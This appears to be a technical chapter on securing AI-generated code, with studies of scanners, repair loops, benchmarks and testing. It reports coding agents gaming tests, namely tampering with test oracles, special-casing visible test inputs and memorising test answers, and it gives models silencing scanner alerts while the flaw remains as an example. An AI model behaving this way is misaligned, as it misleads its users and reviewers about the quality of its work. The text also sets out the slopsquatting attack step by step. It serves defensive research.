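A filter only removes alerts, so it can't recover any of the 194 flaws that Semgrep missed. A model-based scanner can find such flaws because it doesn't depend on an analyser's rules. The scanner gives a model code, such as a file or a diff, and asks it to list weaknesses and their locations. An agent can also look through the rest of the project. If it finds the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, it could report the missing ownership check, which no standard analyser rule covers.

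The evidence in these studies is limited. In Firouzi and Ghafari's experiment, 39% of the code was still vulnerable after GPT-4o had reviewed and revised all of it. The model often described the faulty redirect check as secure. It was able to find and fix the remaining problems, but only after the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects or disguised characters in the address.

Programs were also secure more often when GPT-4o's criticism was specific. The share was 64% when it named a function, a line or a CWE, and 56% when it gave general advice such as "sanitize inputs". This doesn't prove that specific criticism caused the difference, since the model may be more specific about problems it understands well. But asking a model-based scanner about one named weakness at a time takes little effort. The scanner's findings are also likely to change from run to run, whereas a rule-based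 analyser with fixed settings normally gives the same alerts for the same code.

### Packages that don't exist

Analysers mostly check a project's own code, but most programs also install packages written by other people. These usually come from a public registry, PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. An analyser treats a line that imports a package as harmless, whatever the package contains.

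Language models sometimes invent package names. Normally the installation just fails, but an attacker can take advantage of the mistake:

1. The attacker asks one or more models many programming questions and collects the names of packages that don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A developer asks a model a similar question and receives code that uses the same name.
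4. The developer or a coding agent installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on that machine.

Security researchers use the term slopsquatting for publishing malicious packages under names that language models invent. It is cheap because publishing a package is free. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that a large search for invented names costs about $1,160 in model fees.

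In April 2026, Churilov asked five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. In a 2024 study with the same questions, the average was 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The only open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models, but the best rate has hardly changed since 2024.

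These rates are for models answering from memory. Agents that can search a registry may invent fewer names, but Churilov did not test them. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message, but once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds.

All five models suggested the same 104 invented package names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. About half of these names differ from a real package's name by only one character. Attackers have made little use of invented names so far. Of 2,282 names that were unregistered when a model suggested them, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the other registered packages, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to reserve the names. The models also suggested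 at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough, because a malicious package would also pass. The check can also flag a real package as missing, because the name in the code may differ from the name in the registry. In Python, for example, `import yaml` uses the package PyYAML. Churilov at first counted many such imports as invented, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

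A lock file gives some protection. It records the exact version of every package the project uses, including packages that other packages need, and usually a fingerprint of each one's contents. With the right settings, the installer rejects anything that doesn't match, so a package can't change unnoticed after the team has accepted it. But a lock file doesn't help when an agent adds a new malicious package, because the agent can update the file in the same step and record the package's fingerprint as correct. The addition still appears in the diff, where a reviewer can question it.

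A team can close this gap by keeping a list of packages that someone has examined and having CI reject any change that adds a package not on it. CI runs after the code has been written, so the agent may already have installed the package on the developer's machine. A stricter version sends all installations through a private registry that offers only approved packages, so an invented name fails to install even if an attacker has registered it. However, developers have to wait for approval whenever they need a new package. A team that finds this too slow could approve established packages automatically and hold back only those published in the last few weeks, although an attacker who registers a name early enough would get past that rule.

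Developers also need to keep checking packages after approving them, because researchers keep finding flaws in genuine packages. Dependency scanners compare the versions in a lock file with databases of known vulnerabilities and can run every day, even when nobody has changed the code. These scans matter more when agents add more packages, as they did when Andročec's prompts included security requirements.

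## Returning scanner alerts to the model for repair

An alert points to a line and describes a problem, so a team can send it back to the model instead of giving it to a developer. The usual way to do this is a loop:

1. **Generate.** The model writes a program for the task.
2. **Scan.** A static analyser checks the program.
3. **Stop or continue.** The loop ends if the analyser raises no alert or the budget of rounds is spent.
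4. **Repair.** Otherwise, the model receives the task, the program and the alerts and writes a new version, and the loop returns to step 2.

A repair can make a program worse, so the loop also needs a rule for choosing which version to keep. Without that rule, the team gets the last version the model wrote, even if an earlier one was better.

### One round on the invoice function

In the original invoice function, a taint analyser traces the file name from the request to `send_file` and reports path traversal (CWE-22). The model then receives the function with a message such as "Line 5: user input reaches `send_file` and can lead out of the folder. Fix this and keep the function working." A capable model would probably change the last line:

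```python
    return send_from_directory("/srv/invoices", name)
```

The second scan finds nothing, so the loop ends after one repair. The repair removes the path traversal, but customers can still download each other's invoices. Allowing more repairs wouldn't help, because no standard rule covers the missing ownership check and the loop sends the model only the scanner's alerts.

The model might also write this:

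```python
    path = "/srv/invoices/" + name.replace("../", "")
    return send_file(path)
```

This version is no safer, because an attacker who asks for `....//....//etc/passwd` still gets the system file. Deleting each `../` from that text leaves `../../etc/passwd`. But the simple pattern `send_file($FOLDER + $NAME)` no longer matches, so an analyser that relies on it raises no alert and the loop ends here too. The number of alerts is therefore the same for both repairs.

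### Ten rounds with GPT-4o

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop with GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks that tend to lead to security flaws. Bandit supplied security alerts, and Pylint, a general Python analyser, supplied alerts about readability, reliability and maintainability. Each alert had a weight, from 3 for any Pylint message to 30 for a severe security problem.

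In each of up to ten rounds, the tool added the analysers' messages to the flagged lines and prompted GPT-4o to rewrite the whole program. The tool kept the new version if the total weight was no higher than before, but never replaced a program that passed its tests with one that failed them.

| Share of programs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a security alert from Bandit | 45% | 14% |
| a readability alert from Pylint | 84% | 12% |
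| a reliability alert from Pylint | 55% | 11% |
| an error reported by Pylint | 20% | 14% |
| all tests passed | 38% | 48% |

*Results from Blyth and colleagues when the model received all alerts at once*

Giving the model one alert at a time worked worst on most measures and left readability alerts in a third of the programs. Whether it got two, three, five or all of the alerts at once mattered less. Many programs had stopped improving by the third or fourth round, and about 5% of rounds added a security problem.

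These are large reductions in alerts, but they don't show how much safer the programs became, because Bandit both guided the repairs and scored the result. More than half of the final programs also failed their tests. The ten-point gain in correctness can't be credited to the alerts, because the tool also gave GPT-4o the error message when a program failed a test. The same tests then measured the improvement.

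In one example from the paper, GPT-4o had inserted a table name into the text of a database query, which Bandit flagged as possible SQL injection. The repaired version used a placeholder for the name, which is the standard protection. But SQL allows placeholders only for values, not for table names, so the query can never run. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing. The paper counts the alert as resolved, yet any test that counted the rows of a real table would fail.

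### Guidance while the model is writing

A repair loop has the model rewrite the whole program for each repair, including the parts that were fine. Lunghi and colleagues tried to avoid this by checking the code as the model writes it. Their tool runs Semgrep after each line. When Semgrep raises an alert, the tool stops the model, rolls the code back to before the flagged line, and lets the model continue with the alert in its context.

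Steering and Comment are two tested ways of returning a scanner's alerts to the model. Steering adds the alert to the prompt, with a recommended fix and an instruction to apply the fix only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert comes back, the model starts writing the program again from the beginning, because a model that has imported a package tends to keep using it. Comment puts the analyser's message into the code as a comment saying that the model will avoid the issue, and gives no recommended fix.

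The researchers compared these with three methods that revise complete programs. In FDSP, the model explains Bandit's report, proposes several fixes and tries each until Bandit raises no alert. In PromSec, a neural network uses Bandit's findings to steer the rewriting, but the language model never receives the alerts. The third method, self-critique, uses no analyser.

The researchers ran all five on the models and benchmarks they had used to measure the analysers' accuracy: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older Qwen2.5 models on SecEvalPlus, BaxBench and RiskyPy. They again used tests, attacks or a language model to judge which programs were secure, not the guiding analysers. The judging model's verdict matched the engineers' on 28 of the 33 RiskyPy programs whose security two engineers agreed on.

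| Strategy | Works | Works and is secure | Works and raises no alert | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1× |
| Self-critique | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

*DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, from Lunghi and colleagues*

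This was the best case for guidance. Steering raised the functional and secure rate by 12 points, nearly as much as FDSP, using less than a fifth of the tokens. However, scanning after every line and restarting the request made it slower, at 9.6 times as long as plain generation compared with 8 times for FDSP. Self-critique came within a point of Steering without any analyser, so alerts aren't necessary for most of this gain, though they greatly reduced the number of tokens needed. The comparison did not include a plain security reminder, which might also have helped.

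RiskyPy's choice of tasks favours analysers. On SecEvalPlus, where analysers flag few of the insecure programs, Steering raised DeepSeek's rate from 31.4% to 34.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. On BaxBench, it lowered the rate from 38.9% to 28.6%. Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any strategy on any benchmark, and no strategy consistently beat unguided generation.

### When the alert contradicts the task

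The loss on BaxBench came mostly from the Semgrep rule that flags applications for accepting connections from other machines. The tasks require applications to accept such connections because the benchmark runs each one in an isolated container and sends it requests from outside.

In 83 cases, this rule interrupted the model on a task where the program written without guidance had worked. In 79 of them, the model removed the required setting despite a prompt to put the task first. An application without the setting typically accepts connections only from inside its own container, so nobody outside the container can use it. FDSP did even worse. Only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications still worked with it, compared with 65.9% without guidance.

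Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. They label only 38 cases under this rule as broken in their table of outcomes. That count is too low because they label a case "did nothing" whenever the unguided program was already secure, even if the guidance then broke the program.

A broken application can also look secure. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because the attacks could no longer reach the applications. A developer who tests on the machine running the application might also miss the problem, since the application would fail only after deployment.

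Models don't act on every false alarm. Another Semgrep rule warns about requests to web addresses that the program computes while running, but many RiskyPy tasks call for such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of those cases.

Models that only audit code seem to be even more sceptical. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with notes from an analyser, some deliberately false. False claims that a safety check was missing never significantly lowered the models' accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. But false claims that a check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points.

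The difference may depend on what the model can verify. A model can refute a claim that a check is missing by reading the function. But the alert on BaxBench described the code correctly and was wrong only about what the task required. The models had also been asked to write code rather than judge the alert, which may have made them more likely to act on it.

A team can have a model judge each alert before a separate call repairs it. In Liu and Gao's experiment, checking each note in a separate call raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a repair tool built this way. An agent first decides whether a SonarQube warning is real, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. The tool's preferred way to suppress a warning is a comment that silences every warning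 on the line, so a wrong decision can hide other problems too.

Developers do not need a model to judge alerts from a rule that conflicts with the whole project. For example, if the shop's application runs in a container, its developers can switch off the rule about outside connections for the file that starts the server.

### When the fix requires restructuring

Whether guidance helped also depended on the model and on the kind of repair.

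| Flagged code | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | 30 solved, 2 broken (of 99) | 9 solved, 6 broken (of 99) | 0 solved, 2 broken (of 33) |
| `eval` | 21 solved, 0 broken (of 33) | 2 solved, 23 broken (of 63) | 0 solved, 6 broken (of 19) |
| `pickle` | 7 solved, 2 broken (of 12) | 3 solved, 6 broken (of 14) | 1 solved, 4 broken (of 6) |
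| Command run through a shell | 4 solved, 5 broken (of 45) | 1 solved, 3 broken (of 48) | 0 solved, 5 broken (of 18) |

*Outcomes of Steering by rule, from Lunghi and colleagues; in the remaining cases the alert or another flaw remained, or the unguided program was already secure or broken*

Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a hardened one leaves most of the program unchanged. Removing `eval` is harder. If a calculator uses it to work out "2 + 3 * 4", the model has to write code that reads and evaluates arithmetic. DeepSeek usually managed this, while the Qwen models often removed `eval` and broke the program.

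The larger Qwen model has five times as many parameters as the smaller one but did little better, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from another company, and the experiment can't separate these causes. There is also little evidence on individual rules, because only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted a model and many of the cases are repeated runs of the same task.

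### Alerts that disappear while the flaw remains

The second repair of the invoice function, with `name.replace`, is what Lunghi and colleagues call silenced. The rule no longer raises an alert and the program works, but it is still insecure. This happened in 9% to 12% of cases on RiskyPy, depending on the model. The true share of faulty repairs is probably lower, because the label also covers programs where the model fixed the flagged flaw but a different one remained.

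The analyser that guides a repair loop is a poor tool for scoring it, partly because alerts can be silenced without making the program safer. The loop keeps changing the program until the analyser stops raising alerts, so the final count is almost guaranteed to be low. The count falls whether a flaw is repaired or only hidden from the analyser, and it also falls when a false alarm is removed.

On RiskyPy, the researchers scored four analyser-guided strategies (Comment, Steering and two versions of FDSP) both ways on all three models, for 12 comparisons. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 points. The functional and secure rate rose significantly in two, Steering and FDSP on DeepSeek. The benchmark has only 73 tasks, so some smaller real gains may not have reached significance. But the gap between the two measures is far too large for sample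 size alone to explain. In the table for DeepSeek, Steering added 47 points by the analysers' measure and 12 by the independent one.

The 2025 results for GPT-4o, in which the share of programs with security alerts fell from 45% to 14%, therefore need the same caution. Kadam found a similar gap. The analyser-driven repair loop clearly beat best-of-n only on alert counts.

### Warnings inside the model's reasoning

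Reasoning models often draft the program before they answer, so an analyser can check the draft first. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that scans each statement in these drafts as the model completes it. When code matches a rule, the tool inserts a warning into the reasoning with the flagged code and a suggested fix, and the model continues from there.

They tested it on short programming tasks that two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, had answered with insecure code at least once. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

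| What the model received | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Strict security instructions in the prompt | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Warnings during reasoning, standard Semgrep rules | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| Warnings during reasoning, rules tuned on these tasks | 80.5% | 88.3% |
| The same tuned warnings after the answer | 75.9% | 85.1% |

*Functional and secure rate over two benchmarks, reported by Han and colleagues or calculated from their results*

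With the tuned rules, warnings during reasoning did slightly better than warnings after the answer, which took 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens. A team couldn't expect the 80% and 88% on its own code, because a language model had written the rules from insecure answers to the same tasks. When the researchers wrote rules from a random half of the tasks, those rules found 97% of the insecure programs in that half and 7% in the other.

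The standard rules are closer to what a team would have, and they helped much less than adding security instructions to the prompt. Most insecure programs never triggered a warning. The instructions raised token use by 33% to 75% in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. But they need no extra software, so it makes sense to try them before building a repair loop.

Removing the suggested fix from the warning lowered the functional and secure rate by 20 points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma, even though the warning still named the weakness and quoted the code. The suggested fix may also partly explain why Steering, which recommends one, did better than Comment on DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs.

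Han and colleagues also gave the models deliberately false warnings on 15 tasks they had already solved securely. The share of broken programs rose by 5 to 11 percentage points when the warnings came after the answer, compared with at most 4 when they came during reasoning. In a sample of these runs, the models explicitly rejected 45% of the warnings given during reasoning, but accepted 75% of those given afterwards. The later warnings came as a new instruction to fix the code, which probably made them harder to refuse. However, inserting warnings into the reasoning requires control over the running model, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't offer to customers.

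### A failing input instead of an alert

An alert describes a possible problem, and the model has to work out whether and how it could occur. A counterexample is a specific input that makes the program do something insecure. For the invoice function, it could be "Customer 7 requested `1042.pdf`, which belongs to customer 8, and received the file." This example leaves the model little to misinterpret, and it describes a fault that the analysers miss.

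Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, built a repair loop called FALCON on this principle:

1. A language model writes 5 to 10 short attack scripts for each function that has changed. It doesn't predict what a secure program would do.
2. A filter discards scripts that fake a result, for example by replacing the function they are supposed to attack.
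3. The remaining scripts run in an isolated environment, which records what the program does.
4. Fixed rules look for signs of a successful attack in this record, and a language model judges the unclear cases.
5. If an attack succeeded, the coding model receives the input, the record and the reason, and repairs the program.

The researchers compared four kinds of feedback on the 119 short tasks of the CWEval benchmark. They gave GPT-5.4 mini five rounds with each kind and used hidden tests to measure how often its code was both functional and secure.

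| Feedback | Gain by its own measure | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples (FALCON) | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL alerts | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A model's opinion of the source code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Tests written by a model, with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

*Change from the first to the fifth round, from Le and colleagues*

Counterexamples helped the most by far, raising the rate from 61% to 87%. CodeQL's alerts helped a little, and the gain measured by CodeQL was no larger than the real gain. With the other two kinds of feedback, the apparent progress did not show up in the hidden tests. The model-written tests also ran the program, so running it is not enough by itself. Those tests also required the model to predict the correct result, and a wrong prediction can misdirect the repair.

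The gains were much smaller in whole projects. On SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks in real Python projects, FALCON raised the share of tasks that passed the security criterion by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The best average was only about 25%. A program that survives the attacks may still have flaws that none of the scripts target.

One of FALCON's fixed rules covers authorisation bypass, such as the missing ownership check. It applies when the program gives a protected item to a user whom the task describes as unauthorised, so the task has to state that customers may see only their own invoices.

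### When the loop is worth using

Lunghi and colleagues' totals give a rough idea of what a team can gain. Over all rules and benchmarks, they labelled 64 of DeepSeek's 354 cases as solved and 32 as broken. For Qwen2.5-72B, they labelled 15 of 320 as solved and 51 as broken. If the loop runs the project's tests after every repair, restores the earlier version when one fails, and the tests catch every broken program, the team keeps DeepSeek's 64 repairs and none of the breakages. The same tests would undo Qwen's breakages, but it would still repair fewer than 5% of the cases, which hardly justifies the effort, so the team also needs a capable model.

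Building the program after every repair catches many failures. Of the 110 broken programs that Han and colleagues examined, 67 did not compile, mostly because the model had called library functions that didn't exist in the installed version. Tests are less reliable at catching failures caused by alerts that contradict the task, because a server that other machines can't reach may still pass every test on the developer's machine. A team should therefore compare alerts with the specification before sending them to the model.

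Developers can reasonably start with a few scanner rules whose alerts can be fixed without changing code elsewhere. For each rule, a developer can write the recommended repair once and attach it to every alert. If the repair is an exact substitution, such as a safer XML parser, a script may be able to make it without a model. Alerts that require restructuring the code can go to a developer, or to a strong model if the tests cover the code well.

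For the invoice function, the shop could send path traversal alerts to the model with the advice to use `send_from_directory`. After each repair, one test would download a customer's own invoice and another would try to download a different customer's. The second test would fail even after the analyser stopped raising alerts, and the loop could return that failure to the model as a counterexample.

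## Running tests and attacks against the code

Running a program shows what it does with a particular input, which a static analyser can only infer. But it covers only the inputs somebody tried. Le and colleagues measured part of the advantage of running code while building their counterexample loop. GPT-5.2 judged security correctly 88% of the time from a record of what a program had done, and 61% of the time from the source code.

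| Method | Example for the invoice function | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test | A customer downloads their own invoice | Passes even with both faults in the code |
| Security test | A customer requests someone else's invoice | Somebody has to know the rule it checks |
| Fuzzing | A program sends thousands of file names that are empty, very long or full of dots and slashes | Finds crashes more easily than wrong answers |
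| Exploit against a live program | A script logs in over the network and tries to fetch `/etc/passwd` | Takes the most work to set up, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the program is safe |

A fuzzer needs a rule for recognizing failures. A crash is easy to detect, but a reply containing another customer's invoice looks like any other successful reply. A developer can add a rule that no reply may contain another customer's invoice, and the fuzzer can then check it for every input it tries. Writing that rule takes the same knowledge of the shop as writing a security test.

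### A test for the missing ownership check

In the shop's test data, invoice 1042 belongs to customer 8. The helper `log_in` starts a session for a given customer.

```python
def test_only_the_owner_can_read_an_invoice(client):
    log_in(client, customer_id=8)
    assert client.get("/invoice?name=1042.pdf").status_code == 200

    log_in(client, customer_id=7)
    assert client.get("/invoice?name=1042.pdf").status_code == 404
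```

On the original function, the first request succeeds as it should. The second returns the file with status 200 ("OK") instead of 404, so the test fails. The test still fails after a developer replaces `send_file` with `send_from_directory`, although the taint analyser no longer raises an alert. It passes once the function checks that the invoice belongs to the user.

The first request is needed because a test that expects a refusal can pass for the wrong reason. If `1042.pdf` were missing from the test folder, `send_from_directory` would return 404 to everyone, and a test with only the second request would pass even if the function had no ownership check.

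### Code that passes the scan and fails under attack

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, measured how often an attack succeeds on code that two analysers consider clean. They took 1,355 Python files from three security datasets and examined them in three steps:

1. **Scan.** Bandit and Semgrep checked every file. They raised alerts on 701 and none on the other 654.
2. **Suspect.** An agent running the small model GPT-5.4 nano read each clean file five times and named possible weaknesses. The researchers kept those it named in at least three runs, which left 394 suspicions in 235 files.
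3. **Attack.** A second agent, running the same model, wrote attack scripts for each suspicion and ran them in an isolated container. A suspicion counted as confirmed if at least three of five runs produced evidence of a successful attack.

The attacks confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files with a clean scan. Including files with partial evidence raises this to 95 (14.5%). No attack succeeded against another 208 suspected weaknesses, and 46 could not be tested reliably, in some cases perhaps because the container had no network access.

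These rates don't show how often clean code from a coding assistant is open to attack. They could be too low for these files, because the second agent attacked only what the first one suspected. But they are probably too high for everyday code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky scenarios. Only the CyberNative dataset contains code that the researchers describe as generated by language models, and that code is meant to be vulnerable. Attacks confirmed 12 of the 42 suspected weaknesses in CyberNative and 2 of the 37 in SecurityEval, a hand-curated set of programming tasks.

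Some of the confirmed weaknesses also matter more than others. Almost half involved predictable random numbers or excessive use of memory and computing time. Confirming that random numbers are predictable may only require showing that the program uses an ordinary random number generator where it needs a cryptographic one. Both agents can recognise this from the same line of code, so the second agent isn't an independent check on the first. No security analyst reviewed the agents' verdicts.

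Six of the confirmed cases were missing authorisation (CWE-862), which is similar to the fault in the invoice function. Neither analyser had reported missing authorisation in any of the 1,355 files.

The scans took 77 seconds, while the two agents took almost 29 hours and used 96 million tokens, or about 800,000 for each confirmed weakness. Pourleyli and colleagues therefore recommend attacking selected code instead of all of it. The shop could sensibly start with the code that handles logins, payments and private files.

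### How BaxBench and SusVibes test for security

BaxBench and SusVibes test both whether each program works and whether it is secure. BaxBench starts each server program a model writes, checks whether it works and then runs exploits written by experts against it. In Kadam's October 2026 runs, closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon produced a working program that withstood the attacks in 56% to 59% of tasks. The leading open-weight models did so in 40% to 52%.

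SusVibes tests changes to existing projects, which is closer to how most teams use agents. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built its 186 tasks from Python projects in which developers had once written a vulnerable feature and later fixed it:

1. They found a change that repaired a known vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version before the repair and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature.
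3. Another agent described the missing feature in a request that gave no security guidance.
4. The coding agent under test then had to write the feature. The project's existing tests checked whether it worked, and the tests from the repair checked whether it was secure.

The researchers kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both.

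In one task, the agent had to write Django's function for checking a password. Its version gave the right answer but returned immediately when an account had no usable password, while the secure version does dummy work so that the check takes as long as it does for other accounts. An attacker who measures response times could use the difference to find out which usernames exist. An ordinary functional test would not detect this because it doesn't measure time.

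Several groups have since run SusVibes on newer models. Endor Labs, which sells application security software, publishes a ranking of commercial agents called the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026).

| Agent and model | Measured by | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
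| Average of three agents, GPT-5.4 | Le and colleagues | 68.8% | 20.3% | 71% |
| Average of three agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Le and colleagues | 81.9% | 20.8% | 75% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |

*Results on SusVibes; the last column is calculated from the two before it*

The share of secure solutions has roughly doubled since Claude 4 Sonnet, but most working solutions are still insecure. Kadam tested the frontier models of October 2026 and found that they wrote working but insecure code on 38% to 44% of tasks, depending on the model. Cursor with GPT-5.5 did so on 61% of tasks in the table. The newer models may well be better, but the agents and scoring may differ between these tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

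Every SusVibes task involves a feature that a human programmer once got wrong, so agents probably do better on ordinary work. The problem extends beyond Python. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, which covers seven languages, Wu, Ge and colleagues found that six agents wrote working programs for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote programs that were both working and secure for 25% of the tasks.

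### What hints about the vulnerability changed

Zhao and colleagues tested two security hints on SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, using prompts that already contained a general security reminder. With the reminder alone, 106 of 186 solutions worked, and 22 of those were also secure. When the prompt also named the weakness that the task was likely to provoke, 103 solutions worked and 28 of those were secure. When the agent instead chose the likely weaknesses from a list before writing the code, 93 worked and 27 of those were secure.

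The agent chose about seven weaknesses per task but often missed relevant ones. Its choices included 67% of the relevant weaknesses for solutions that were secure and 56% for solutions that worked but were insecure.

Security hints in a prompt can also make the results look better than they are. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports three runs of 28 BaxBench tasks, or 84 programs for each kind of prompt. Without a reminder, 73 programs worked, and 51 of those (70%) withstood the attacks. With exact instructions against the expected weaknesses, 58 programs worked, and 49 of those (84%) withstood the attacks. The secure share of working programs rose, but the number of programs that were both working and secure fell by two. In the larger published results, the same kind of prompt raised that number, so the small loss here may be due to chance. A team comparing prompts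 should count the programs that pass both kinds of test, because a prompt can raise the secure share simply by causing insecure programs to stop working.

### Who writes the tests

A model that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose it writes code that lets any logged-in customer open any invoice, including other customers' invoices. Its tests might check only that a logged-in customer can open an invoice and that a visitor who hasn't logged in cannot. Both tests would pass, and the test report would show that the invoice function had been tested for access control.

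Wu, Ge and colleagues describe a case in which Kimi-K3 had to write a Java class that imports archives of settings in YAML, a text format for structured data. The model wrote its own test with 27 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and extended the test to 33 checks. The class passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a function that lets an uploaded file create objects of any type in the program. The model's own testing had not revealed this vulnerability.

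*SecureVibe* (2026) reports that agents producing insecure code were less likely to plan, write code or run tests for security requirements that the task left unstated. Taking more steps doesn't seem to solve this by itself. In Wu, Ge and colleagues' experiment, secure solutions mostly took about as many steps as insecure ones.

The simplest way to keep the code's assumptions out of the tests is for a person to write the tests first. A developer who knows the ownership rule can write the test above before any code exists, and the agent can then work on the code until the test passes. This takes time, and developers can make a test too specific. Zhao and colleagues found that security tests written for a particular repair could reject other solutions that were just as secure, so people had to review all the tests and revise some.

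Generating tests from the specification takes less of the developer's time. A model receives the requirements but not the code, so it can't copy the code's mistakes into the tests. It can still miss the same unstated rules as the model that wrote the code, because both work from the same specification. Across six models, Wu, Ge and colleagues found that 34% of attempts at tasks about memory errors produced working and secure programs, compared with 18% for tasks about access control and under 1% for tasks where the program had to withhold information. Using a different model to write the tests might help, because the models succeeded on different tasks. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six wrote a working and secure program, while the best single model did so for 25%.

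Model-written tests can also be wrong. In Le and colleagues' repair loop, tests with model-written expected results led to apparent progress that hidden tests did not confirm. On SusVibes, the filter in their own system rejected 11% of its attack scripts as unsound.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests can detect faults. A tool makes a small change to the program, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the tests have detected the fault. If they all pass, either a test is missing or the change doesn't affect the program's behavior.

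| Change to the corrected invoice function | Test that the owner gets the file | Test that another customer gets 404 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the ownership check | Passes | Fails |
| Replace `!=` with `==` in the check | Fails | Fails |
| Return 403 ("forbidden") instead of 404 | Passes | Fails |
| Send the file with `send_file` and a joined path | Passes | Passes |

*Constructed example; the two tests are the two halves of the test above*

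If a team had only the first test, the first mutant would reveal that nothing checks the ownership rule. The last change survives both tests, and a test that requests `../../etc/passwd` wouldn't detect it either, because the database lookup already rejects that name. The main burden of mutation testing is that developers have to decide whether such survivors matter and rerun the tests for every change. Mutation testing also can't reveal a rule missing from both the code and the tests, since the tool only alters existing code.

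Researchers who build security benchmarks use the same idea with real faults. Wu, Ge and colleagues found that many tests in an existing collection of vulnerabilities searched the source code for certain text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comment. Five security experts rewrote the tests with help from a model. They accepted a set of tests only if the security test failed on the vulnerable program and passed on the repaired one. They also pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable program as comments and checked that the security test still failed.

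None of these experiments compares the three approaches on the same code, but the approaches work well together. The shop's developers could write the few tests that depend on its own rules, let a model write the rest from the specification, and use mutants to find gaps in the tests. If they have time for only one, they could write the tests for the shop's own rules, since those are the hardest to get any other way.

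### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that works until the tests pass can also get there by the wrong route. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies several kinds of this behaviour. In test-oracle tampering, the agent changes the tests, the expected outputs or the markers that skip a test. In visible-test overfitting, it writes code that works only for the inputs in the tests it can see. For the invoice function, that could be:

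```python
    if name == "1042.pdf" and current_user.id == 7:
        abort(404)
```

With these two lines, the original function passes the ownership test, but they protect only one invoice from one customer.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures how far success on visible tests exceeds success on hidden ones. Agents receive a specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features, as real users would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. It also grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

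*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as a measure of gaming, which is probably too harsh. An agent may implement each feature properly but fail to make the features work together. The result is just as bad for the team, but better integration tests might help fix this kind of mistake, whereas an agent that special-cases inputs may also special-case the new tests.

Counts of tampering also need careful reading because violations differ in severity. *The Verification Horizon* includes an example of an agent that acknowledged a restriction on changing tests and then added a separate test file to the project. This broke the rule, but adding a test is much less serious than deleting one.

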